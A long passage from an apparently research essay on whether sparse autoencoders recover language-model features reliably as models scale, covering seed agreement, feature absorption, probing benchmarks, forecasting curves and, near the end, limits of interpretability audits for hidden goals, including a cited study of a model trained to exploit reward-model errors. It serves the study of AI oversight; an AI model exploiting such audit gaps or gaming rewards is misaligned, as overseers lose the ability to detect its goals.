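The Gemma researchers also removed 19 of their 212 data points before fitting their floors, nine of them because the error had risen with width. They reasoned that the formula doesn't allow such a rise, and undertraining is a plausible cause, since most of the removed points came from the two largest widths. But the removal means that the fits can't be used to show that error never rises. The researchers also compared the floor with alternatives, including a curve with a soft bend at some critical width, and the floor fitted best at five of the six layers. This is some evidence against a threshold in width, but it doesn't bear on whether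 there is a threshold in model size or in the network's active count.

A better test would compare tokens within one model. Gao and colleagues found that tokens later in a text are harder to reconstruct, and they suspect that those tokens' activations contain more features. If so, position could roughly substitute for the number of active features. A threshold should then produce a bend in the curve of recovery against position, and the bend should come later in a model with more dimensions and a similar number of active features. The test would need texts longer than the 64 tokens they used and a measure other than reconstruction error.

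### Why a smooth error curve leaves the question open

Reconstruction error can stay the same when feature recovery fails. Without noise, the ℓ1 solver reproduces every activation exactly, even past the threshold, where it picks the wrong features. The theory that predicts an abrupt failure of recovery therefore also predicts a flat error curve across the threshold.

SAEs can hide a wrong code behind a low error too, as Plascencia's did, although a limit on active entries makes this harder.

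Error is also insensitive to rare features. In Michaud and colleagues' model without curved features, a width exponent of 0.18, as in the GPT-4 law, means that the i-th most common feature appears with frequency proportional to i^(−1.18). Suppose there are ten million such features, equally strong when active and with directions at right angles to each other. The nine million rarest would account for only 2.7% of the variance. If SAEs recovered every feature in one language model but missed these nine million in the next, the share of features recovered would fall from 100% to 10%, but the error would rise by less than three percentage points. That is about half the difference in error that Koriagin and colleagues found between Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B.

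## Measuring feature quality beyond reconstruction

Even without a list of the true features, researchers can test for properties that correctly recovered features ought to have. Such features should reappear in a retrained SAE, fire whenever their concept is present, help detect it, have a clear description, and change the model's behaviour in the expected way when edited. An SAE can pass any one of these tests with wrong features and fail some of them even with correct ones.

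### Agreement between seeds

SAE training starts from random weights. If the activations determine the features, two SAEs that differ only in their random seed should learn the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 entries on the output of a neuron layer in Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They paired the entries one to one and counted a pair as shared only if its two encoder directions and its two decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the entries were shared. Across nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's entries had no match in any of the other eight.

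Agreement fell when the SAE was wider or more entries could fire, and rose with longer training. It was 30% for an SAE with 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B. That comparison changes both the SAE's width and the language model, so it can't separate their effects.

SAEs trained with different seeds can disagree even when all their features are correct. Suppose a model has 100,000 equally useful features and each SAE perfectly recovers a random 32,768 of them. Two of these SAEs would share only about a third of their entries. But if this explained the disagreement, wider SAEs should agree more, and Paulo and Belrose found that they agree less. SAEs can also agree on a wrong feature. In the earlier "dog" and "labrador" example, the merged direction has the lowest loss, so SAEs trained with different seeds should all learn the same mistake.

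*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had reported that ordinary SAEs learn similar features across seeds. Part of the conflict comes from the type of SAE. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained up to 96 SAEs per setting on GPT-2's residual stream. For each entry they calculated how often a direction with a cosine of 0.7 or more reappeared in the other runs. They called an entry stable if this happened in at least 95% of runs, and unstable if it happened in at most 5%:

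| SAE with 16,384 entries | Active entries | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90% | 60% | 4% |

The ReLU SAE is the most reproducible and the worst at reconstruction. More training helps TopK only up to a point, since about 8% of its entries were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

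The language model seems to rely less on unstable entries. These entries fire less often, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the unstable entries still did much less damage to reconstruction and next-token prediction. Many unstable entries respond to letter patterns, such as "Tro" at the start of a word.

As a group, though, the unstable entries occupy much the same part of activation space in every run, so they are not pure noise. To see how that could happen, the researchers planted 100 features in 32 dimensions and confined 20 of them to a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though the SAEs kept finding the plane itself. Some instability in real models may arise the same way, with the SAE finding the right region but dividing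 it up differently each time.

### Absorption and splitting

Seed agreement compares SAEs only with each other. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) compared them with an external property that anyone can check, the first letter of a word. They trained a simple linear classifier for each letter on Gemma-2-2B's activations and looked for SAE entries that detected the same letter.

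One entry appeared to mean "starts with S" and had an F1 of 0.81, but it didn't fire on the word "short". An entry for variants of "short" fired instead. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the classifier's direction for S, about a fifth of the main entry's, but it fired about five times as strongly and so contributed a similar amount. Switching it off badly damaged the model's ability to name the first letter. Switching it off had no noticeable effect if the part of its direction that pointed towards "starts with S" was removed first. The SAE's reconstruction therefore still included the general feature, but through the entry for "short", where nobody would look for it.

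They then measured how often this happens. Among words that the classifier gets right but all the main entries for the letter miss, they counted a case as absorption when one other entry pointed at least slightly in the letter's direction and had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. The rate was higher in SAEs with 65,000 entries than in SAEs with 16,000, and higher in sparser SAEs. The count is conservative because it leaves out cases where several entries share the absorbed feature or where the main entry still fires weakly. They also found absorption in SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

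Width probably matters because absorption requires a specialised entry that can take over from the general one. A narrow SAE may have no entry for "short", in which case its "starts with S" entry has to fire on that word. Each specialised entry that a wider SAE adds creates another case where the general entry can fail to fire.

Splitting is less harmful. In one SAE, "starts with L" had split into one entry for capital L and one for lower case, and a researcher who finds both has lost nothing. Splitting also isn't evidence that the network lacks the general concept. Dorrell discusses an entry for base64 (a way of writing data as text) that wider SAEs replace with separate entries for digits, letters and other cases. Dorrell argues that ordinary dictionary learning would split such a hierarchy even if the network also represented the general concept.

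First letters form an unusually strict hierarchy, since every instance of "short" starts with S. The earlier calculation of merged directions suggests that the problem is milder for looser relationships.

### Sparse probing and strong baselines

If SAE entries correspond to the model's concepts, a classifier built on a few of them should do well, particularly when labelled examples are scarce. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. They used Gemma-2-9B for the main results and repeated the core ones on Llama-3.1-8B. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE entries whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these classifiers with five standard methods applied to the raw activations.

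Their comparison simulates having to pick a method before seeing the test data. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, first from the standard methods alone and then with SAE classifiers added. An SAE classifier was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Adding SAE classifiers also didn't help when there were very few examples or the classes were unbalanced. With deliberately wrong labels, a single SAE classifier did no better than ordinary logistic regression.

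SAE classifiers also often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One entry scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. It scored only 0.64 on French translations because it had learned the English phrase rather than the concept.

Earlier work by a team at Anthropic found a small advantage for SAEs, and Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak baseline can produce one. When classifiers used only the last token of each text, SAEs outperformed the baseline on 2.2% of datasets. That share rose to 19.6% when the SAE classifier could combine activity from every token, then fell to 8.7% when the baseline could combine tokens too.

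The entries could still be true. An SAE's code is calculated from the raw activation, so it can't contain information the activation lacks, and a classifier with enough labels can find its own direction. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even a perfect list of the model's features might give only a mild advantage.

Width made almost no difference to the score between 16,000 and a million entries, while SAEs with more active entries scored higher. The lack of a width effect is weak evidence about recovery in general because the tasks use concepts that people can name and collect examples of. These concepts tend to be common, so the score, like reconstruction error, can fail to reflect the loss of rare features.

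### Automated explanations

A million entries are too many to read by hand, so researchers have a language model describe each one from texts that activate it. As in the earlier test on neurons, a judge model then uses only the description to predict which new texts will activate the entry, and the judge's accuracy is the score.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with eight measures of SAE quality, uses 14 test texts per entry, ten of them chosen at random. Random text rarely activates any given entry, so a judge that always predicts "inactive" would already score about 71%, leaving only about 29 percentage points for improvement.

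Explanation scores rise with width in every type of SAE tested, and sparser SAEs often score better too. But a narrow pattern is easier to describe than a broad one. An entry for "short" will score well even if it has absorbed part of "starts with S", because the description only has to predict when the entry fires. The specialisation that worsens absorption can therefore improve the explanation score.

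A control with an untrained language model is more worrying. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-1B and on a copy with random weights, and the explanation scores for the random copy were only slightly lower. A random network's activations still carry information about the input token, so its SAE can learn token patterns that the judge can describe. Gerasimov and colleagues saw the same with a random GPT-2, but seed agreement exposed the problem in that case, because the share of stable entries collapsed.

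The two tests can also give different results for the same entry. Paulo and Belrose found that entries appearing in more runs with different seeds had better explanations on average, but many that appeared in only one run also had good ones. So any single SAE is probably missing some features that a person would find meaningful.

### Editing features

A description of a feature can be accurate even if the network never uses that feature. Interventions test more directly whether the network uses it, by changing the feature's activation and observing the effects downstream.

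Karvonen and colleagues include several such tests. In one, they train a classifier on biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female, so it learns gender along with profession. They then set the 20 SAE entries most closely tied to gender to zero and test the classifier on a balanced set. The score, called spurious correlation removal, is the share of the possible improvement that zeroing these entries achieves. In another test, RAVEL, they try to change the language model's output so that it places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language Parisians speak.

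Setting entries to zero is a stricter test than steering. A researcher can often steer a model by adjusting one or two entries, even if the concept is spread over fifty, but deleting the concept requires finding all fifty. Absorbed features should make this harder, because some of the information about gender will be in entries that appear to be about something else.

For most types of SAE, spurious correlation removal gets worse as width grows from 4,000 to 65,000 entries. Karvonen and colleagues found this decline whether they used 5 entries, 500, or numbers in between, which suggests that it doesn't happen just because 20 entries are a smaller share of a wider SAE. They suspect splitting and absorption. Matryoshka SAEs improve with width. The researchers present them as the only exception, although one of their figures also shows ReLU SAEs improving between 16,000 and 65,000 entries, starting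 from the lowest scores of any type.

These tests don't transfer well between language models. Matryoshka SAEs have a clear advantage on spurious correlation removal in Gemma-2-2B but none in Pythia-160M. The researchers attribute this to the smaller model's weaker concepts of things like profession. If so, scores could differ between models because of the models' abilities, even when the SAEs recover features equally well. Targeted probe perturbation, which checks whether removing one class's entries leaves the other classes unaffected, even gave better scores on the random Pythia-1B than on the trained one.

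### What extra width improves and what it worsens

Most of the evidence on width comes from the benchmark's collection of over 200 SAEs and from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2 with up to a million entries each. The table combines this evidence with results from the other studies.

| Measure | Wider SAE | More active entries |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss after substitution | Better | Better |
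| Explanation score | Better | Often worse |
| Probing with several entries | Almost unchanged | Better |
| Seed agreement | Worse in one study, mixed in another | Worse for TopK, nearly flat for JumpReLU |
| Absorption | Worse, but only slightly for Matryoshka | Better |
| Spurious correlation removal | Worse for most types, better for Matryoshka | Best at moderate numbers |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Worse in Gemma Scope | Better |

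The last row is weak evidence because Chanin's audit found that seed noise in that test can be nearly as large as the average score.

Every SAE in the benchmark's own collection also received the same 500 million training tokens, so the widest had the fewest examples per entry. Undertraining could therefore explain some of the apparent harm from width. It is less likely to explain all of it, because most scores for SAEs with 16,000 entries made most of their gains by 50 million tokens. But nobody ran the same check on the wider SAEs.

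Bigger dictionaries look better if we track only loss and explanation scores, but over the same range their entries become steadily less reliable at firing every time their concept appears. We can't decide which criterion is right from any single number, and Karvonen and colleagues chose not to combine their measures into one.

### Why imperfect features can still be useful

Many SAE researchers would accept most of this and keep using SAEs. Paulo and Belrose themselves call an SAE's features a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. On this view, it doesn't matter that another seed would have given different features, as long as the ones they have lead to findings that someone can confirm by other means.

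One entry in an SAE for Gemma-2-9B seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, but its activations repeatedly conflicted with the labels in CoLA, a dataset of grammatical judgements. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 of the labels, and the majority vote differed from the label in 25% of cases. On the mislabelled sentences, the entry did far better than logistic regression. This may be because a flexible classifier learns the errors in its training labels, while a single entry is much less able to fit them. Another entry showed that the AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

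In both cases the researchers later found that ordinary logistic regression could have exposed the same flaw. The SAE's advantage was convenience, since it offered several separate, already labelled suggestions, whereas logistic regression gives one combined direction. They also mention earlier studies in which SAEs helped remove bias from a classifier, find undesirable features in a model that scores answers, and stop a model from writing a certain kind of code when labelled data were scarce. Each study examined one case in detail, and some compared SAEs with simpler methods more rigorously than others. Shi and colleagues likewise conclude that recovered features are useful for detection and intervention in particular settings.

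I find this defence convincing for discovery and steering, where one good feature is enough. It also works for audits that look for a problem, since a single confirmed finding is valuable however many others the SAE misses. It doesn't work for an audit meant to show that a problem is absent, because the problem could be among the cases the SAE misses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, says it is still unclear whether current methods of this kind are suitable and sufficient for the critical failures that behavioural tests handle poorly.

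Newer designs repair some of the faults. Matryoshka SAEs had the best results on five of the benchmark's eight measures at typical sparsity, though their reconstruction was slightly worse. Their advantage often disappeared above 200 active entries. To reduce seed dependence, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the entries from many runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the result. The new SAE had far fewer unstable entries and explained about as much variance as a standard one. Its single-entry probing score rose from 0.656 to 0.673 and its explanation score from 0.818 to 0.850, while two intervention scores fell a little. The method needs several full training runs, and the evidence for it comes from GPT-2.

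### One jump and very few model sizes

Nearly all of these series drift up or down with width. The clearest exception is in the seed-agreement data for Pythia-160M, where the share of unstable entries was:

| Layer | 16,384 entries | 32,768 entries | 65,536 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.6% | 10.9% | 4.9% |
| 7 | 6.2% | 9.6% | 46.8% |
| 10 | 6.4% | 7.7% | 11.4% |

At layer 7, the unstable share rises by 3 percentage points in the second-to-last doubling and by 37 in the last. The stable share rises from 51% to 57% and then falls to 32%. Neither the 37-point rise nor the 25-point fall reaches the 50 points in the working definition of abrupt failure, but the definition was meant to catch this pattern.

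I doubt that the jump marks a recovery threshold, because the layers on either side show nothing similar, and neither do GPT-2 or Gemma-2-2B at the same widths. A failed training setup could produce the same numbers. For example, if many entries stopped firing early in training, their directions would stay close to their random starting points and match nothing in other runs. Counting the entries that never fire in those SAEs would be an easy way to check. Whatever the cause, the jump appeared with a wider SAE and the same language model.

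There is hardly any data on how feature quality changes across a series of model sizes. Chanin and colleagues covered three language models from three families, with between 0.5 and 2 billion parameters, and Kantamneni and colleagues used two models of almost equal size. In the data from Gerasimov and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B had fewer unstable entries than the much smaller GPT-2 (0.5–4% against 3–22%, depending on the layer, in dictionaries of 16,384 entries). Paulo and Belrose saw the opposite when they went from Pythia to Llama. Both comparisons confound model size with architecture and training data.

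Gemma 2 2B and 9B are the only two models from the same family with a full set of benchmark scores. Width has similar effects in both. But the working definition requires three sizes spanning two doublings in dimensions, and the larger of these two models has only about 1.6 times as many dimensions as the smaller.

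## Turning the evidence into a forecast

The synthetic test proposed earlier would show whether a trained SAE's recovery ever collapses. For language models, the question is whether it collapses at sizes that somebody will build. Researchers could test this by planting features in a real model. They would pick a few thousand random directions, add each to a random sample of tokens at a known strength, and train an SAE on the altered activations. They would calculate F1 from how reliably an entry fires when its planted feature is present. The question to forecast is whether this score fails abruptly, in the sense already defined, as the language model gets wider.

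Planted features are probably easier to find than the model's own, because they don't depend on one another. A low score would therefore suggest that recovery of the model's own features is also poor, but a high score would be only weak evidence that it is good.

### Rival outcomes

| Outcome | Planted features today | As models get wider | Effect of a better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow decline to a floor | Mostly found | Each doubling costs a little less than the one before | Raises the whole curve |
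| Crossing a threshold | Mostly found | Little change, then a collapse that starts with the densest tokens | Moves the collapse to a larger model |
| Already failed | Mostly missed | Scores stay low | Could be large, even on the same model |
| Better methods move the limit | Found or missed | Old methods get worse while new ones keep up | Outpaces the growth of the models |

Better methods could arrive under any of the other outcomes, so it is simplest to assume at first that everyone keeps using today's SAEs.

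Suppose a forecaster starts with equal odds on slow decline, a future collapse at some threshold, and failure that has already happened. The smooth reconstruction curves barely change these odds, because they are compatible with all three outcomes. The tests on synthetic data are more informative, and they count against a future collapse. SAEs can only collapse later if they work well now, but most fail tests that a solver with the true dictionary passes easily.

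These results are perhaps twice as likely if recovery has already failed as if a threshold lies ahead, and 1.5 times as likely if recovery is declining slowly. Equal starting odds then become 1.5 to 1 to 2, or 33% for slow decline, 22% for a threshold ahead and 44% for a failure that has already happened. The factors of 2 and 1.5 are judgement calls. They are small because the tests conflict (TopK found nearly all the features in one of them) and because artificial data may be a poor guide to language models.

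Some evidence suggests that better methods could help. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that classical dictionary learning clearly benefits from starting with a TopK SAE's dictionary, though not with those of other SAEs. But with 5,000 features, even classical learning found directions with an average cosine of only about 0.25 to the true ones, possibly because it had too few samples.

### Three curves through the same points

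The usual way to forecast is to fit a curve and extend it. Here is an invented data set in which recovery declines slowly across five models, from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters (N, in billions). Three curves fit it:

- Power law with a floor: R = 0.70 + 0.20 · N^(−0.15)
- Broken power law: R = 0.895 · N^(−0.0256), multiplied by (N/200)^(−0.4) once N passes 200
- Logistic threshold: the power law with a floor, divided by 1 + (N/500)³

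| Parameters (billions) | Invented data | Power law with a floor | Broken power law | Logistic threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 30 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 300 | – | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | – | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.09 |

All three curves fit the five points to within 0.01. At a trillion parameters, one order of magnitude further out, they give 0.77, 0.39 and 0.09. Only the logistic curve meets the working definition of abrupt. Measuring a new model with 300 billion parameters would show that something had gone wrong, but not whether it was the bend or the collapse, because those two curves are only 0.01 apart at that size.

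*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) points out that if a break is sharp enough, points from before it can't be used to predict what follows, even with unlimited training runs. A flat stretch isn't reassuring either, because it can mean that the curve is levelling off or that it hasn't reached its steep part yet, as *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) explains.

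*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) compares curve shapes by holding out some of the data. This is normally a good check, but it works only if the break falls among the held-out points. If we hold out the 100-billion model here, all three curves still predict it.

Even if the power law is certain, the floor is as uncertain here as it is for reconstruction error. A floor of 0.41 with an exponent of 0.05 fits the same five points to within 0.01. It gives 0.76 at a trillion parameters, almost the same as before, but a very different limit. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes how, for ordinary loss curves, uncertainty about the exponent matters more with each further factor of ten in scale, and how having to estimate the floor adds to that uncertainty.

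Badly tuned training can distort the data points. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted loss curves to language models with 4 to 34 million parameters. They saw no scaling law when they used four combinations of training settings per size, but got an accurate one with 256. The smallest models were the most sensitive to the settings. If SAEs behave similarly, poor tuning on small models would lower the left end of a recovery curve and could hide a real decline. Lourie and colleagues also warn that extrapolating a loss compounds small errors, even when the scaling law is real.

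The curves alone therefore can't determine the forecast. The case for a logistic curve has to rest on the compressed-sensing calculations and on estimates of where a model stands relative to the limit.

### A forecast tested on larger models

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, forecast how well probes (classifiers that read a model's activations) would work on larger models, then checked the forecast. They trained probes to detect six things, including false statements, sycophancy and jailbreaks, in 20 models from five families, with up to 72 billion parameters. Their error measure is 0 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for guessing.

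With a million labels, the error on false statements fell from 0.18 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 in the largest. The fitted law is

E(N) = 0.15 · N^(−0.22)

so each doubling of model size cuts the error by about 14%. Larger models also needed fewer labels. To get halfway from guessing to its best error, a probe needed 8,200 labels on the smallest model and 240 on the largest.

Wu and Wei recorded a prediction for each larger model before measuring it. The predictions were within 0.02 of the result in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. This record is useful, but the predictions are less precise for the largest models, where 0.02 can be over a third of the measured error.

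Readability improved with model size here, which counts against a general collapse for concepts that people can name and label, at least up to 72 billion parameters. It is weaker evidence about dictionary recovery, because a probe looks for one known concept using labels, whereas an SAE has to find all the concepts without them. Larger models also encode more facts, and a probe can't detect whether a statement is false if the model doesn't encode the relevant fact. Some of the improvement may therefore come from those additional facts rather than from cleaner features.

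### Leading indicators

Since a recovery curve can stay smooth until just before a collapse, a forecaster needs other measurements, ideally on at least three model sizes from one family. Tracking several of them helps because a break can appear in one measure and not in another. For example, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports an acceleration on several measures of AI capability but none on an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no external tools.

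Planting features is the most direct way to measure recovery. Researchers should vary how often each planted feature appears and how strong it is, then score how well the SAE recovers both its direction and its firing pattern. The baseline is the same SAE trained on artificial activations in which a known, small number of features are active at once. If the score falls on the real model but not on the baseline, the model's own activity is interfering with recovery.

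Forecasters can estimate the active count, k, by finding the smallest number of SAE entries that keeps the rise in prediction loss below a fixed absolute amount. This estimate is biased, but the bias may be similar across model sizes, so the trend is more trustworthy than the level. They can then compare the trend with the growth in width, d. When d doubles, a doubling of the count is no cause for alarm if n also grows in proportion, but a near tripling means that k is growing as about d^1.5 and the model is moving towards the limit.

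Researchers can easily measure disagreement between seeds by training five SAEs per model size, keeping M/d constant, and counting the entries that reappear in the other runs. Interpreting the disagreement is harder, but planted features also help with this. If the SAEs all recover the planted features but differ on the model's own features, they can still find a fixed direction, and the disagreement may only reflect different ways of dividing up related features.

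Iterative solvers give a more specific warning, because they slow down near the threshold. Consider approximate message passing, a fast solver for random dictionaries. Once it is close to the answer, each step multiplies the squared error by about S/d, where S is the statistical dimension from the threshold calculation. This ratio reaches 1 exactly at the threshold. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions without noise, the number of steps needed to cut the squared error by a factor of a million is:

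| Active features (k) | S/d | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 12 |
| 200 | 0.59 | 26 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 74 |
| 360 | 0.97 | about 480 |

The slowdown begins well before k reaches the limit of 373, while the solver still recovers every code. On a real model, researchers would have to use a learned dictionary, where near-duplicate directions can slow a solver or stop it from converging even when no threshold is near. A rise in the solver's step count from sparse tokens to dense ones within a single model would therefore be better evidence of a nearby threshold than a high overall count.

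Dense tokens should also fail first. In the earlier example, where the logarithm of the active count had a standard deviation of 0.5, the densest 1% of tokens have at least 3.2 times the median count, so they reach the limit when the median is only 31% of it. If k grows as d² and the limit grows roughly as d, this happens in a model about 3.2 times narrower than the one in which half of all tokens fail. At constant proportions, the narrower model has about 30 times fewer parameters. Scoring dense tokens separately could therefore give several years of warning.

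Rare features can also fail because the SAE sees too few examples of them. If only the rarest planted features disappear, training on more activations may recover them. If common and rare features both disappear on dense tokens, the more likely cause is that too many features share one activation, and more data may not help.

### From model size to calendar time

To turn a threshold in model size into a date, we need to know how fast models grow. New data show how fast they improve, which is a different rate. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, a measure of how badly they predict unseen text before any later training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a report from the evaluation group METR, covers 13 of these models, tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase. The loss fell by about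 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one.

Lower loss doesn't determine n or k, so bringing a forecast of feature recovery forward by the same factor would be a mistake. If a model gets wider but stores the same features, they interfere less, so its loss falls and it moves away from the threshold. A model of fixed width that learns to store features it used to ignore would show the same loss curve, but it would move towards the threshold.

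Loss can also fall with no change in width. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on the public data sets and training recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. They measured efficiency with benchmark scores, so the results are indirect evidence about loss.

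A model can also change a great deal while its loss stays the same. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning could change which features are active without affecting the loss curve.

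The new trend may also not continue. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the delayed research and spare computing power all at once. If so, part of the fall is a one-off. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that a small test set and a change of tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, may have distorted the curve, but doubts that its shape is an artefact. Forecasters also can't simply pool the curves of different companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token.

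A safer conversion starts from width. On one of the growth paths worked out earlier, with k growing as d^1.5 and n as d², a model crosses the threshold at 4.3 times its starting width, or about 80 times its parameters at constant proportions. That would take a little over six years if parameter counts doubled every year, and about three if they doubled every six months. If laboratories stopped making models wider, it might never happen. That last case is plausible, since Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a pause in the growth of pretraining, caused by a shortage of chips and by more efficient ways to turn computing power into performance.

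### A worked conditional forecast

How likely is an abrupt failure over the next two doublings of width, whenever they occur? At constant proportions, those doublings mean 64 times as many parameters. The assumptions are that k grows as d^1.5, that n grows in proportion to k, and that researchers keep using today's SAEs.

On these assumptions, the load (the ratio of k to the solver's limit) doubles. Nobody knows today's load, since estimates of k differ by more than a factor of a thousand. If it lies between 0.01 and 10, with each factor of ten equally likely, the chance of crossing the limit is 10%. This is because a model crosses only if its load starts between 0.5 and 1, which is a tenth of the range on a logarithmic scale.

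A crossing produces an abrupt failure only if the SAE's recovery is high enough beforehand and then drops steeply. The update above gives a 56% chance that recovery has not already failed. The drop would be steep for an iterative solver, but recovery declines gradually for a one-pass reader that keeps the k largest readings, so 40% is a reasonable guess for the chance of a steep drop in SAEs. Multiplying these two probabilities by the chance of a crossing gives about a 2% chance of abrupt failure.

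| Change to the assumptions | Crossing | Enough to lose | Steep drop | Abrupt failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 56% | 40% | 2% |
| k grows in proportion to d | 0% | 56% | 40% | 0% |
| k grows as d² | 20% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Load today is between 0.1 and 1 | 30% | 56% | 40% | 7% |
| SAEs work almost as well as a solver | 10% | 90% | 90% | 8% |
| The last three changes together | 60% | 90% | 90% | 49% |
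| A new method doubles the limit in time | 0% | 56% | 40% | 0% |

The 2% is much less informative than the spread from 0% to 49%. Most of that spread comes from today's load and how fast k grows, both of which researchers could measure. Better methods can raise the estimate by making SAEs work almost as well as a solver, or lower it by raising the limit. Multiplying the three chances also treats them as independent, which they probably aren't, because an SAE that still works well is more likely to belong to a model with a low load.

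These figures assume that researchers group tokens with similar active counts before scoring them. If they instead average over all tokens and k grows as d^1.5, the score can drop abruptly only when the logarithm of the active count has a standard deviation below about 0.23, which means two-thirds of tokens have counts within roughly a quarter of the median. Active counts in real text probably vary more than that.

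The calculation also leaves out the separate limit set by training data. If n grows as d^1.5, the algorithm of Kabashima and colleagues needs 16 times as many activations after the two doublings, so an SAE training set of fixed size could become too small even if the load never reached 1.

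## What a sudden failure would mean for safety plans

A collapse in feature recovery would ruin some safety plans without affecting others. It would most damage plans that treat a clean audit as evidence that a model has no hidden goal. Developers rely very little on such evidence today. But their confidence in current models comes largely from the models' limited abilities, and that reason weakens as models improve.

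### What each kind of plan needs

To rule out a secret goal that nobody gave the model, a developer who relies on reading features would need to recover nearly all of them. A few good features can still be enough to find a lead, such as a feature for flattering graders that is active in an odd place. Behavioural tests and monitoring of the model's written reasoning don't use features.

| Plan | Recovery it needs | After a collapse |
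|---|---|---|
| Ruling out a hidden goal | Nearly every feature, including rare ones | A clean result means almost nothing |
| Finding leads in an audit | Some features | Fewer good leads and more false ones |
| Behavioural tests, reading written reasoning | None | No direct effect |

Auditors looking for leads can succeed even with poor recovery if a problem leaves several traces. If any of 20 features would reveal the problem, and auditors have an independent 4% chance of recovering each, they have a 56% chance of recovering at least one. In a collapse, the chances would probably not be independent, because features active on the same dense tokens would tend to fail together.

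Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested this kind of search in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score AI answers, then asked four teams who didn't know this to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, using SAE features, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, failed. The exercise shows that features can help with an audit, but a team told that something is wrong has an easier job than one that must decide when to stop looking.

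### Two developers' positions on SAEs

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the more ambitious aim in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He hopes researchers will eventually be able to give a model something like a brain scan, with a high chance of revealing tendencies to lie or seek power. Anthropic's goal in the essay is to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

Amodei writes that researchers had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If so, they had recovered 3% or less. Detecting most problems doesn't require recovering most features, since serious problems might involve common ones, but Amodei gives no reason to expect that they would.

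Google DeepMind's interpretability team, by contrast, gave basic SAE research a lower priority after trying to detect harmful intent in users' requests. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that a simple linear probe on the raw activations worked very well, even on kinds of request missing from its training data. Probes built on SAE entries did worse on those unfamiliar requests. The team still considered SAEs useful for exploring a model when researchers don't yet know what to look for.

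*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) extended the change of emphasis to the team's whole programme. The team would start from a concrete safety problem, measure progress on a task that stands in for it, and try the simplest method first. Reverse-engineering a whole network was no longer the main aim. If SAE recovery collapsed, this programme would lose one of several tools, whereas Amodei's brain scan would need a replacement for SAEs.

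### What current assurance rests on

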